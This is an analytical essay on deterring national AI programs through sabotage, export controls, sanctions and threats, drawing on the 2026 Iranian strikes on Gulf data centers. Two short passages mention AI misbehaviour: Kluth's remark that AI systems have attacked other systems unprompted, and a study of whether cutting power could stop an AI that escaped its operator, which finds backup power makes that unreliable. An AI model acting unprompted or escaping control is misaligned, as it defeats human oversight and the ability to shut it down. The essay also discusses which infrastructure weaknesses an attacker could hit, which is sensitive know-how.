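In the same war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates in early March, and a drone that landed nearby damaged another in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). Cloud companies normally protect customers by dividing each region into separate groups of buildings called availability zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual backup plans failed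 because the strikes took out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once.

Repairs have taken longer than Amazon first expected. In the spring it estimated "several months" (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). In mid-September it still could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of the Emirati zones, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers lost data permanently. But most Bahrain customers had already moved their work to other regions before the region lost a second zone in April and closed entirely. Amazon helped others restart elsewhere, from backups where they had them.

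An AI developer that kept copies of its weights in another country would probably still have them after such an attack but lose the use of the building for more than half a year. Moving its work elsewhere would be harder than it is for a bank, since few places have hundreds of thousands of spare AI chips. AI sites are also bigger targets than the cloud facilities in the Gulf. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* puts the cost of each gigawatt of AI capacity at $50 billion or more, including the servers.

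Whether a few strikes could cripple a national program depends on how concentrated its chips are. Delaney calls computing power "very centralized" and relatively easy to destroy, but even the largest sites hold only a small share of the world's total. In a study of chip smuggling, Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly 3% of the global stock. That implies a global stock equivalent to about 22 million H100s. Project Rainier, one of the best-known AI sites in the United States, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, which is about 2% of the world's AI computing power if those processors are comparable to H100s.

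An attacker might need to hit only one site to stop one company's training run, but it would have to hit many more to stop a government that could give that company chips from elsewhere. Destroying Rainier, for example, could be a disaster for Anthropic and still leave the country with most of its chips.

### Strikes on chip factories

Chip production is far more concentrated than chip use. TSMC handles nearly all leading-edge chip fabrication and packaging in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI. Packaging joins processors to their memory, and few factories can do it for AI chips. Two of the world's three main makers of memory for these chips, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean.

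An attack on these factories stops the supply of new chips but leaves installed ones working, so a program that has enough chips for its next training run can finish that run. Afterwards the shortage grows each month, and the target can do little about it until somebody rebuilds the factories or expands others, which would take years. The damage is also hard to confine to one country. TSMC mainly supplies American companies, but China also depends on its chips, which it buys or smuggles.

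### How long strikes would delay a program

A quantitative model built to test the MAIM proposal estimates how long attacks on data centers and factories would delay an AI program. It measures progress in effective compute, the amount of computation available multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles. The model sets the level of effective compute a country needs to build a superhuman AI researcher or superintelligence, then compares when the country would reach that level with and without an attack.

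The inputs come from other people's forecasts. Romeo Dean's projection supplies the growth of the world's computing power, and Epoch AI's data on chip clusters and leading developers supply each country's share and how it is spread across sites. A model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplies software progress, which speeds up when researchers have more computing power for experiments and AI assistants. China's share starts at about 14% of the world total. That estimate comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tried to count every chip China had acquired, and from a companion article that worked backwards from what Chinese models need. The strike model lowers the share to 9% by the time of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will have partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote access. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies that the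 share may already be that low. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's, then China has about 9%.

In the mildest scenarios, the attacker targets either the largest data centers or the supply chain. Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's current computing power delays it very little, because each year's new chips add more capacity than the previous year's. Attacking the chip supply produces a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but it works best early. It loses most of its effect at about the time when powerful models would give governments clear evidence of danger, because by then the target already has most of the chips it needs.

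The medium scenario combines the attack on installed chips with the attack on the factories. This does not raise the peak delay much, but it keeps the attack effective for longer, because a target that has lost its installed chips depends on new ones. The maximal scenario slows the target far more than the other scenarios. It attacks the factories, destroys 90% of existing capacity, and then destroys 90% of whatever the target adds each month, indefinitely.

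A simple calculation shows why the combination matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's stock of chips triples every year, that old chips never wear out, that software doesn't improve, and that the country reaches its goal once it has a certain number of chips.

| What the attacker destroys | Delay if the goal needs the number of chips already installed | Delay if the goal needs nine times as many |
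|---|---|---|
| 90% of installed chips | 7 months | 1 month |
| 90% of all future additions | None | 24 months |
| Both | 25 months | 25 months |

In the first row, normal growth replaces the lost chips within 7 months. Two years after the attack, the country has 8.1 times its original stock instead of 9 times, and it reaches 9 times about a month later. If the stock only doubled every year, recovery would take 11 months. In the second row, an attack on supply does nothing to a country that already has all the chips it needs. Only an attacker who targets both existing chips and the supply of new ones has an effective option both early and late.

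The strike model includes software progress, which the table leaves out. An attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by no more than three years in any of the model's scenarios. Its author suggests treating physical sabotage in general as a delay of one to five years. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues, without a model, that deterrence could slow AI but is unlikely to halt it permanently, because better algorithms and better chips don't depend on big clusters in particular places.

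The target can shorten the delay by changing who uses the surviving chips. In the model, its government can give the leading lab 90% of the country's remaining computing power, and of everything added later, to use only for research. This nearly cancels the medium attack. Suppose the lab had a quarter of the country's computing power before the attack and, as the model assumes, spent 37% of that on serving customers. That left about 16% of the national total for research. If an attack destroys 80% of the country's chips and the lab gets 90% of the rest, it has 18% of the original total, slightly more than before. If the attack destroys 90%, the lab still has 9%. After one of the model's milder attacks, the lab can progress faster than it would have in peacetime. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow the American project might therefore speed it up, by prompting the US government to seize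 other owners' chips for the leading lab.

Taking those chips would hurt the companies and customers who had been using them, so the target's government would decide who bore the harm from the attack.

Even a limited delay requires a very large attack. The model's author conservatively counts several dozen targets, including data centers and chip factories, and some would need more than one strike because they have several halls or power connections. Mazarr's estimate of AI-related targets in each country runs into the hundreds. The attack would be hard for the United States and, the author thinks, almost infeasible for China. China would have to hit more sites at greater distance, and its armed forces are less able to operate so far from home. Wrecking the factories that supply American companies would also cut off many of China's own chips, and an American counterattack on its smaller stock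 could leave it further behind than when it started.

### How much the strike model proves

The model assumes that the target's government and investors keep building on the original schedule after an attack. Its author concedes that private investors and insurers might not, and events in the Gulf give them some reason for caution. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a five-gigawatt complex in the Emirates but had still not signed a lease more than six months after the strikes. Governments could replace the private money, but arranging it would take time. The chip shortage that CNAS describes would also slow recovery if it kept supply below the model's forecast. The true delay might therefore be longer than the model estimates.

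The delay would also be longer if AI did less to speed up AI research, because software would improve more slowly and the damage to hardware would matter for longer. The three-year limit depends on a forecast that AI systems nobody has built yet will improve software so fast that the target soon needs far fewer chips.

Other simplifications favor the attacker. The model takes the share of chips destroyed as given, without accounting for whether the missiles would get through. It also treats China's computing power as measurable, although estimates vary widely. The assumption that a government could hand scattered chips to one lab probably favors the target, since chips of different kinds in different buildings are less useful for a single training run than the same number in one cluster. The model can't reliably predict the length of the delay to within a year or two. But the quick recovery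 from a single strike on data centers follows from the rapid growth in the number of chips, as the simple calculation shows, and doesn't depend on the model's finer details.

A delay of up to three years could still make the target lose its lead, unless an attack on the chip factories also delays its rival. A threatener that fears superintelligence no matter who controls it would have to attack again, and the sustained campaign in the model amounts to an open-ended war.

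MIRI's tabletop exercises, in which sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either, support the same conclusion. But the sabotage was commonly covert, and MIRI calls the games a limited sample. They are also weaker evidence about hardware because the people who design or run a tabletop exercise usually decide how much damage each attack does, so the outcome partly reflects what they already believed. The players kept choosing to continue, and the games may be better evidence about those choices than about how long a real program would need to recover.

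### Export controls

A threatener can also restrict the chips a rival can buy. The United States has tried to do this to China since October 2022. The target loses future purchases but keeps its installed chips, its researchers and its algorithms. It can recover by smuggling chips, renting access to them abroad or learning to make its own.

Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's total computing power. The 90% range for smuggled computing power is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. On the median figures, China would have about 1.3 million H100-equivalents without smuggled chips, instead of 2 million.

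An AI program can also rent computing power without importing anything. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), in a separate paper on chip controls, notes that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company's parent is foreign. The Commerce Department therefore has few ways to prevent foreigners from using data centers in the United States. It could attach conditions to the chips it allows to be exported, but has generally not done so. Carnegie suggests that Washington may have left the gap open on purpose, since cloud access keeps customers with American companies and lets the government see what Chinese companies are doing. Washington could also threaten to close the gap later.

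It is harder to judge how much the controls have accomplished. Anthropic credits them, along with American and allied innovation, for the democracies' lead in computing power, but it competes with Chinese developers and has an interest in keeping them short of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one and estimates that this amounts to a lead of one or two years. It also notes that China has no equivalent of the enormous American spending on data centers. That difference in spending means some of the gap would exist without any controls.

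A large overall chip deficit doesn't prevent China from doing a large training run. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that China has enough chips to match the biggest American runs if it concentrates them. It used a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs for comparison, and the largest clusters have since grown. But if China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, it could still match Rainier with roughly a quarter of them. CSIS expects the restriction to matter more by 2030, when a single leading model may need millions of GPUs. That agrees with the table above, where losing future chips causes no delay at first but a two-year delay later on.

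A country short of chips could also steal a finished model. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model and so stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind. Delaney adds that China might still lack the chips to use the model as much as its owners could. Export controls would then limit what China could do with superintelligence, even if they had failed to keep China from getting it.

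As practiced, these controls mostly deny China chips without deterring it. If the United States withholds chips regardless of how China behaves, China gains nothing by restraining its AI research. To deter China, the United States would have to offer chips in return for restraint and threaten to cut them off if China went too far. American policy has recently moved toward allowing sales, but not in return for restraint. According to *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, from the business data vendor WireScreen, leading chips can now be sold to China if the US Treasury takes 25% of the revenue. This payment requirement gives China no reason to slow its AI program.

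### MIRI's case for an earlier red line

Attacks on chip supply work best early, so a threatener might do better to act long before anybody is close to superintelligence. MIRI considers fully automated AI research the latest possible point at which to react. It recommends moving the red line earlier, to either advanced chip fabrication or the gathering of enough chips in data centers to train frontier models.

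A factory or a large data center is much easier to observe than a change in how a company does its research. An earlier line also leaves more time to respond, and at that stage more of the program still depends on chips that an attack or an embargo could cut off. This would ease a problem identified in the strike model: attacks work best when the evidence for launching them is weakest. Governments would only have to agree in advance on a size beyond which nobody may build, rather than prove that a project was close to superintelligence.

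MIRI acknowledges that this would delay other benefits of advanced AI. The chips used to train a dangerous model also serve customers and run scientific software, and the strike model assumes that the leading lab uses 37% of its computing power for customers. A limit on fabrication would make those uses more expensive. CNAS already warns that rising prices could shut researchers out and asks Congress for more public computing power. Under MIRI's limits, governments would probably also have to ration chips to keep the richest companies from buying most of them.

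An earlier line also requires the target to give up more. A ban on automated AI research still lets a country build advanced AI in slower, more closely supervised ways, and in the previous section's example a fairly weak threat was enough to make it choose those. A ban on large clusters rules them out too, so the threatener would need a stronger threat to prevent violations, although it would find them easier to see.

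MIRI published its proposal in April 2025. Clusters on the scale of Rainier now exist, so a line at the concentration of chips would probably require the United States to shut down or divide sites American companies have already paid for, which would be compellence. A line at new fabrication plants would still leave room for deterrence, since it would mainly restrict factories that companies haven't yet built. MIRI also asks, but leaves for later research, why governments have not already gone beyond export controls and used threats or sabotage to stop AI progress.

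## Threatening costs outside the program

A state that can't attack a rival's AI program, or needs more than the few years' delay an attack might bring, can threaten something else the rival values.

### Sanctions, embargoes and cyberattacks

A state can threaten trade or financial sanctions if the target needs its customers or banks. The United States can threaten the most targets this way, because banks worldwide need dollars and therefore American banks. It can freeze a foreign government's deposits almost at once. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, but Russia was still fighting three years later. The wider damage from lost trade and investment takes years to build up. Sanctions on China would also cost the United States far more than those on Russia, because American companies and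 shoppers buy so much from China.

A government can also target the developer instead of the state behind it. The European Union could ban an American company's AI products, which would take effect quickly and deprive Europeans only of those products. Losing a large market might worry the company's board more than it would worry a president who expected AI to decide the competition with China. It would also leave the company less money for chips, so part of the effect would be denial.

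An embargo on critical materials can hurt sooner than general sanctions. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. It began requiring export licenses for several of them in April 2025, and within about two months some carmakers had halted production lines for lack of parts. The seller loses little revenue, but each embargo gives buyers a reason to stockpile and to open mines elsewhere, which weakens later threats. An embargo is punishment when it hurts industries that AI training doesn't depend on, such as carmaking, but it is denial when it cuts off companies that make chipmaking equipment.

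Several states, including the United States, China and Russia, can carry out cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. The damage is immediate once the attacker has access, but getting access can take months. The attacker also can't prove that it has access without showing the target what to repair, which makes the threat hard to believe. And the damage may not last. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, the utilities restored it within hours.

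Help Net Security notes that cyber operations leave less evidence of who acted. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that anonymous sabotage can still deter. Anonymous punishment can't, because a government whose grid goes down for unknown reasons doesn't know that the outage is a response to its AI program, or that halting the program would end it. The punisher therefore has to identify itself and accept retaliation.

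### Military force and nuclear threats

Military action against non-AI assets could mean blockading ports, seizing ships or bombing bases and power plants. The United States could do this to almost any country. China is strongest near its own coast, and smaller powers can hit whatever their drones and missiles can reach. Bombing does damage in hours, but a blockade may take months to deplete the target's stocks.

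The threatener has to expect retaliation, and countries outside the dispute suffer too. Sullivan reported for Bloomberg at the April ceasefire in the Iran war that six weeks of fighting had killed thousands of people and caused a global energy crisis. The choice of targets can also create legal problems. President Trump had threatened to destroy Iran's bridges, power plants and water treatment facilities. Legal experts told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026) that wide-scale destruction of infrastructure without distinguishing civilian from military targets would be a war crime under international and American law.

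Nine states could also threaten a nuclear attack. They would not need trade with the target or access to its networks, and those with long-range missiles would not need nearby bases. The threat can frighten the target as soon as a leader makes it, and the missiles would arrive in well under an hour. If the target also has nuclear weapons, as the United States and China do, its retaliation could destroy the attacker too.

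### Iran's threats against data centers in the Gulf

Iran used data centers as hostages in the spring of 2026, in a war that was not about AI development. American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on February 28, and Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against Gulf states (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, 2026). The barrage damaged three Amazon facilities and also hit airports, ports and residential areas (Reuters, *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities*, 2026). Chan's *Iran’s revenge* (Associated Press, 2026) described the disruption in the first days as localized and limited.

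Iran's explanation for the first strikes was partly military. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes Iran's Fars News Agency, which claimed that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because such centers support enemy military and intelligence work. The American military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence work. If Iran hoped to interrupt that work, the attack was partly denial, although it would have denied the United States a wartime service rather than the ability to develop better AI. Kahn found no public evidence that the attack interrupted anything. Iran may also have described accidental damage as deliberate, since Help Net Security attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a downed drone.

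The later threats were more clearly attempts at punishment. On March 31 Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) named 18 companies as potential targets, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, and accused American technology firms of helping to plan assassinations of Iranians (bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026)). Two days later the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's cloud center in Bahrain in retaliation for further killings (Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026)). Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* also reported a strike, but Amazon declined to comment on it.

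In early April the IRGC released a video threatening Stargate UAE, an AI campus for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that this was the first time the IRGC had named the site. The IRGC said that if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, Iran would destroy Israeli power and communications facilities and those of companies in the region with American shareholders. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Threatens to Bomb $30B Stargate AI Datacenter in the UAE* gives the full wording of the threat and puts the campus's planned first phase at 200 megawatts, about a quarter of what Project Rainier draws. The campus was still under construction, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*.

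Iran chose Stargate as a target because it was valuable, easy to find and within range, as an oil terminal or a luxury hotel might have been. Destroying it would not have stopped any American bombers from flying. Data centers are also fragile for their price. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, says an attacker can take one fully offline by knocking out some of its chillers.

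The United States did not carry out its threat against the power plants. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump held off less than two hours before his April 7 deadline, on condition that Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire and reopened the Strait of Hormuz. Iran never carried out the Stargate attack. Its threat against Stargate does not deserve much credit for this outcome, because Trump had other reasons to hold off. Iran was offering to reopen a strait that much of the world's energy supply depends on, Pakistan was pressing Trump to back off, and his own threat had drawn international condemnation. Iran had also paired its threats with a promise. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, reports that Iran's foreign minister offered to stop counterattacks and allow safe passage through the strait if strikes on Iran ceased.

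The earlier threat against the 18 companies seems to have failed, since Iran says it had to carry it out. Amazon's losses were real but bearable for so large a company. The Czech site Centrum.cz, in *Cloud není připraven na válku*, reports that Amazon had given customers $150 million in credits by the end of April, not counting the cost of repairs. The American government decided whether to keep bombing, but it did not own the buildings, and the Gulf residents who couldn't pay bills or order deliveries had no say in that decision.

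The fighting and the strikes later resumed. In July Iran said it had hit Amazon's data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Drecksler's *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026) says Iran described the attack as revenge for American strikes on facilities at Darkhoveyn. It adds that Bloomberg found damage at two sites in satellite images, but the images did not show how severe the damage was.

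Iran's threats were believable because it was already at war with the United States and had little left to lose by carrying them out. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argues that the earlier strikes made the threat against Stargate credible, and that such targets remained at risk during the ceasefire. But if China threatened American data centers in the Gulf to stop an AI project in Indiana, it would have to start a war to carry out the threat, so Washington would have more reason to think it was bluffing.

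### The problem of proportion

Stargate UAE is worth about $30 billion, and the American economy produces about $30 trillion a year. If American leaders valued lasting global dominance at just one year of national output, deterring them would require threatening about a thousand such sites. If they thought the project had only a one-in-ten chance of bringing dominance, it would still require threatening about a hundred. MIRI similarly argues that ordinary losses look small to a government that expects either dominance or destruction.

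The threatener can raise the stakes by threatening a ruinous war, but the target doubts that threat because the war would ruin the threatener too. This creates a problem of proportion, because the punishments the target does believe in are mild enough for it to tolerate.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend large threats on moral grounds. They write that a bid for total dominance "can be considered an act of war", so sabotage would be a proportionate act of self-defense. They concede that governments don't yet see building superintelligence this way, but expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger. The argument works much better for sabotage than for punishment, because disabling a dangerous project removes the danger the state claims to be defending itself against. If a state instead bombs a port because of a training run, the run continues, and the state will struggle to persuade other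 governments that it was defending itself.

Smaller demands do more to solve the problem. In the earlier illustrative model, stopping a program worth 100 took a punishment of 118.75, assuming the target sees an 80% chance of punishment. Suppose the threatener asks only for inspections, and the target would lose 10 by admitting inspectors, through lost secrets and inconvenience. A punishment of 12.5 is then enough. Sanctions might plausibly do that much harm, and the threatener might plausibly impose them.

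MIRI suggests that an escalation ladder can also make threats more credible. A state shows its determination by carrying out a small threat and then a larger one, but each step hurts the threatening state too. The target may conclude from a series of small punishments that the state is unwilling to inflict larger ones.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance is the classical answer to this disbelief. No sane leader would decide to start a nuclear war over a training run, but a leader might blockade a port, knowing that a frightened captain could open fire and that neither government might be able to stop what followed. The target only has to believe that the blockade will happen and that blockades are dangerous. Kluth compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Each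 side tries to show that it will tolerate the danger longer than the other.

The tactic suits short crises better than an AI program that takes years. Suppose a standoff carries a 1% chance of nuclear war each month. One month might be enough to make the target reconsider, but if neither side gives way, the cumulative chance reaches 11% after a year and 21% after two. If the target halts, the threatener withdraws its ships. The target can then secretly restart its program, and the threatener has to be willing to create the danger again.

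It also works best when one side cares more than the other, which the MAIM proposal gives little reason to expect. If both governments think the race will decide their survival, both will accept great danger, and neither can count on the other to back down.

A difference in beliefs about AI could break the tie. In the model, a threatener that feared only a rival's dominance had barely enough reason to run a 1% risk of losing 10,000 in a catastrophe. If it also sees a 10% chance that the rival's project will escape control and do equally great harm, its expected loss from letting the project continue rises by 1,000, far more than the expected loss of 100 from a 1% risk of war. The threat can work even if the rival doesn't share this fear, as long as it recognizes that the fear is sincere. A government's threats might therefore be more believable if it has publicly argued for years that superintelligence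 could kill everyone, though other governments would suspect it of exaggerating to gain that credibility.

Kluth points out that Schelling's two adversaries control the means of causing a disaster, whereas AI systems have already attacked other systems without anyone telling them to. If AI agents can cause a dangerous incident on their own, the targeted government can't reliably end the danger by complying, so it has less reason to give in. It also may not be able to tell whether an incident was a deliberate warning.

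### Threatening unrelated assets to win inspections

In the MAIM proposal, the threat of sabotage is meant to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular. A threatener wants to sabotage a project only once the project crosses a red line, but it can't reliably tell when that happens without inspectors. The target knows this, so it has little reason to fear sabotage and therefore little reason to let inspectors in.

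MIRI thinks a threatener could avoid this problem by targeting assets that have no clear link to dangerous AI development, such as harmless AI projects or things unrelated to AI. The threat can depend on the refusal of inspections, which is visible without any inspectors, so the threatener no longer has to know what is happening inside a laboratory or which of a company's buildings houses the dangerous work. Ordinary data centers could then serve as hostages in an AI dispute, much as they did in the Gulf.

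MIRI says this kind of coercion appears to be unprecedented and is unenthusiastic about recommending it. There is at least a partial precedent, because governments have used sanctions to press for nuclear inspections. But states have good reasons to resist blackmail, and MIRI warns that any access they grant under pressure would need close checking.

The demand for inspections might still be useful if the target refuses, because refusal is some evidence that it has a forbidden project. A government that is secretly racing could lose everything it hopes to gain from the race by admitting inspectors, while a government with no such project would lose little. The evidence is weak, though, because an innocent government also has military and commercial secrets to protect, and may fear that inspectors will identify targets for an attack.

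Hendrycks and Khoja think states can begin deterring each other without inspections, which could be added later to supplement spying. Intelligence agencies already have the job of spying on rivals' AI industries, and most AI companies guard their secrets poorly. They cite projections that an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice it. They also think a threat doesn't need a precise red line. The United States has never defined exactly which cyberattacks could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Early, limited acts of sabotage could show a rival that it had gone too far, and talks could make the limits clearer over time.

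The espionage argument does resolve the circularity, provided the spies are good enough, because the threatener needs only enough information to make the target worry about getting caught, not proof. The ambiguity argument helps less. Everybody would notice if the American grid went down, so the only uncertainty is how Washington would respond. With automated AI research, the threatener may not know whether a rival has crossed the red line, and making the line vague doesn't make a crossing easier to detect. The grid's survival is also weak evidence that vague threats work, because rivals have had other reasons not to attack it.

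If the spies fail, a threatener can still avoid hitting unrelated assets by adopting the earlier, more visible red line that MIRI prefers.

### States with few other options

The United States and China can threaten each other's programs, withhold supplies and offer to slow down in return. Most other states can do little of this. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make chips or chipmaking machines and could withhold them, but that would be denial rather than punishment. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are also formal American allies, and Taiwan relies on American support.

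Russia is the clearest case of a nuclear power with a weak AI program. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to first try disrupting its rivals' development or stealing their best models. They think it might choose preventive war if it lost hope of both. They also doubt that Russia would trust an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Russia has little AI progress it could give up in exchange for its rivals' restraint, and it sells few things that American AI companies need, so it would have to rely heavily on cyberattacks and its nuclear arsenal. North Korea is in a similar position and has even less trade to cut off.

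A state like this faces two countries racing to develop AI. If Russia frightened the United States into halting, China might finish instead, and Russia would have risked a war only to change which country dominated it. Russia would do better to threaten whichever country crossed the line first, but that would mean confronting China, on which the Russian economy depends heavily. A smaller demand is therefore attractive, such as a share in the technology or a seat among the inspectors.

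States without nuclear weapons or a strong AI industry have to threaten whatever is nearby. Iran couldn't reach a data center in Indiana, but it could reach American property in the Gulf and close the Strait of Hormuz. Countries that depend on American chips and AI services can't easily do even that. Researchers covered by Help Net Security compare these countries to an air force that buys its planes from a foreign supplier, which can cut it off. Such a country could lose its own access to advanced AI long before its threats slowed anyone else's program.

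## How hardening and concealment weaken each threat

A target can use the time before an attack to make its AI program harder to find, harder to hit and quicker to repair. Companies already do some of this to guard against thieves and power cuts. The table gives the main options, with rough costs and times.

| Measure | Cost and time | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Burial | Very high; many years | Cut off power, cooling and data links |
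| Air defense | High; weeks if the government already has the equipment | Fire more than the defense can stop; attack through computer networks |
| Dispersal | Moderate; can even speed up construction | Attack shared software, cables or the chip supply |
| Backup power | Moderate; often already in place | Hit generators or fuel deliveries |
| Spare chips | High; depends on how soon chips arrive | Hit the spares too |
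| Copied weights | Almost none; hours | Steal a copy |
| Computer security | Moderate, plus slower research; years for the strictest kind | Recruit insiders; use force |
| Secrecy | Low at first, but it hampers hiring and shared research; months | See large buildings from space |

### Burial and air defense

MAIM's proponents argue that hardening is prohibitively slow and expensive. They estimate that an underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars.

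The delay is the stronger part of this argument. The largest AI data centers take under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If an ordinary site takes 20 months, a buried one would take five to just over eight years. A government that expected superintelligence within three years would finish its bunker too late. It could keep working above ground in the meantime, but its rivals would see the digging and might strike before the bunker was finished.

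Cost looks like less of an obstacle. At the $50 billion per gigawatt cited earlier, a five-gigawatt complex costs $250 billion above ground, so the estimate of several hundred billion dollars is roughly the price of a very large AI site anywhere. Much of that money buys chips the owner would need anyway. A government could also bury only the part that does its most sensitive research. Unless digging accounts for most of the estimate, cost alone would probably not stop a government that expected to gain global dominance.

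Burial also gives only partial protection. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a buried version of Project Rainier would have to remove about 750 megawatts of heat through cooling equipment connected to the surface. An attacker could bomb that equipment or the power lines, which would idle the chips until the owner made repairs.

A government that already owns air defenses can move them to a data center much faster than it can build one underground, but air defenses don't always stop an attack. The Emirates had modern air defenses, and Iranian drones still reached Amazon's sites there. If a defense stops 80% of incoming missiles, an attacker who fires ten at one building still has an 89% chance of landing at least one.

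Defending several dozen sites would still help the target, because the attacker would then need hundreds of missiles, and nobody could mistake a strike that large for an accident or a limited warning. Air defense may therefore do more to raise the attacker's cost, K, than to lower the attack's chance of success, q.

### Spreading training across many sites

A target can also spread training across many sites so that no single one is worth destroying. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) defines "distributed training" as training that a central organization coordinates across distant groups of chips, and "decentralised training" as training on chips that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. A government is very unlikely to train its most valuable model on strangers' chips, so distributed training matters more here.

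Usually, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. The sites then exchange and combine their adjustments. This requires fast connections, because chips sit idle while they wait for adjustments from other sites.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a design for a 10-gigawatt training run, about 13 times Rainier's power. It puts data centers beside 23 existing gas power plants with spare capacity and connects them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. Epoch AI concludes that this is technically feasible. The design would also make the run much harder to destroy, though it is meant to solve local electricity shortages and nobody has tested it under attack.

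Companies have already built parts of such a system. Google trained its first Gemini model across several sites, according to Lockwood's *multicluster training*. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel saying Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to link its data centers. That sum is about a fifth of the cost of one gigawatt of AI capacity. By late 2025, Microsoft, Google and others were building connected sites of about a gigawatt each, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

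Ordinary training requires thousands of identical chips to stay in near-perfect sync, but newer methods need less communication. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that lets distant data centers train together over slower connections and copes better with hardware failures. The method is meant for ordinary breakdowns, but a training run that can continue after a machine fails may also be able to continue after a bombing.

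Suppose an attack on any one site has an 80% chance of destroying it. If all the chips are at one site, q is 0.8. If the target instead spreads them evenly over 23 sites, and the attacker has to destroy 90% of the chips to stop the program, it must destroy at least 21 sites. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance of that is about 13%.

Dispersal does not increase the total number of chips. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* puts European capacity at about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2026. Even connecting all of them would give Europe only about a quarter of Rainier's capacity, assuming Rainier's processors are comparable. A dispersed program also remains vulnerable to an attack on chip factories.

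The connections also create new targets. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions includes secretly hiring American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, but a repair crew can splice a cable far sooner than anyone can replace a data center. A flaw in shared software is more serious, because the attacker could use it at all 23 sites in the example at once, which would undo the advantage of having more than one site.

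Dispersal may protect the target without delaying its program. RAND notes that utilities are usually more willing to promise power to several smaller sites than to a single very large one, and that the owner can apply for all the connections at the same time. Companies therefore have a reason to disperse even if they never consider sabotage.

### Backup power

Attacking the electricity supply may be an unreliable way to stop an AI program without destroying it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, examines whether American authorities could cut power to stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It concludes that cutting power from the grid is "at best a weak backstop", partly because on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events that severed their grid connections.

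Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else, has had several such events. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Christie) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 70 data centers switched to backup power at once when a high-voltage line failed in July 2024. About 40 did the same in February 2025. On July 22, 2026, another line failed and data centers using 3.8 gigawatts dropped off the grid. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that this was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator.

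*Sudden power outage at Virginia data centers* (Shafaqna, 2026) quotes Dominion Energy's explanation that the data centers' own controls, not the power company, disconnected them from the grid and started their backup systems. These controls protect equipment from unstable power, but an attacker who cut the line would trigger the same response.

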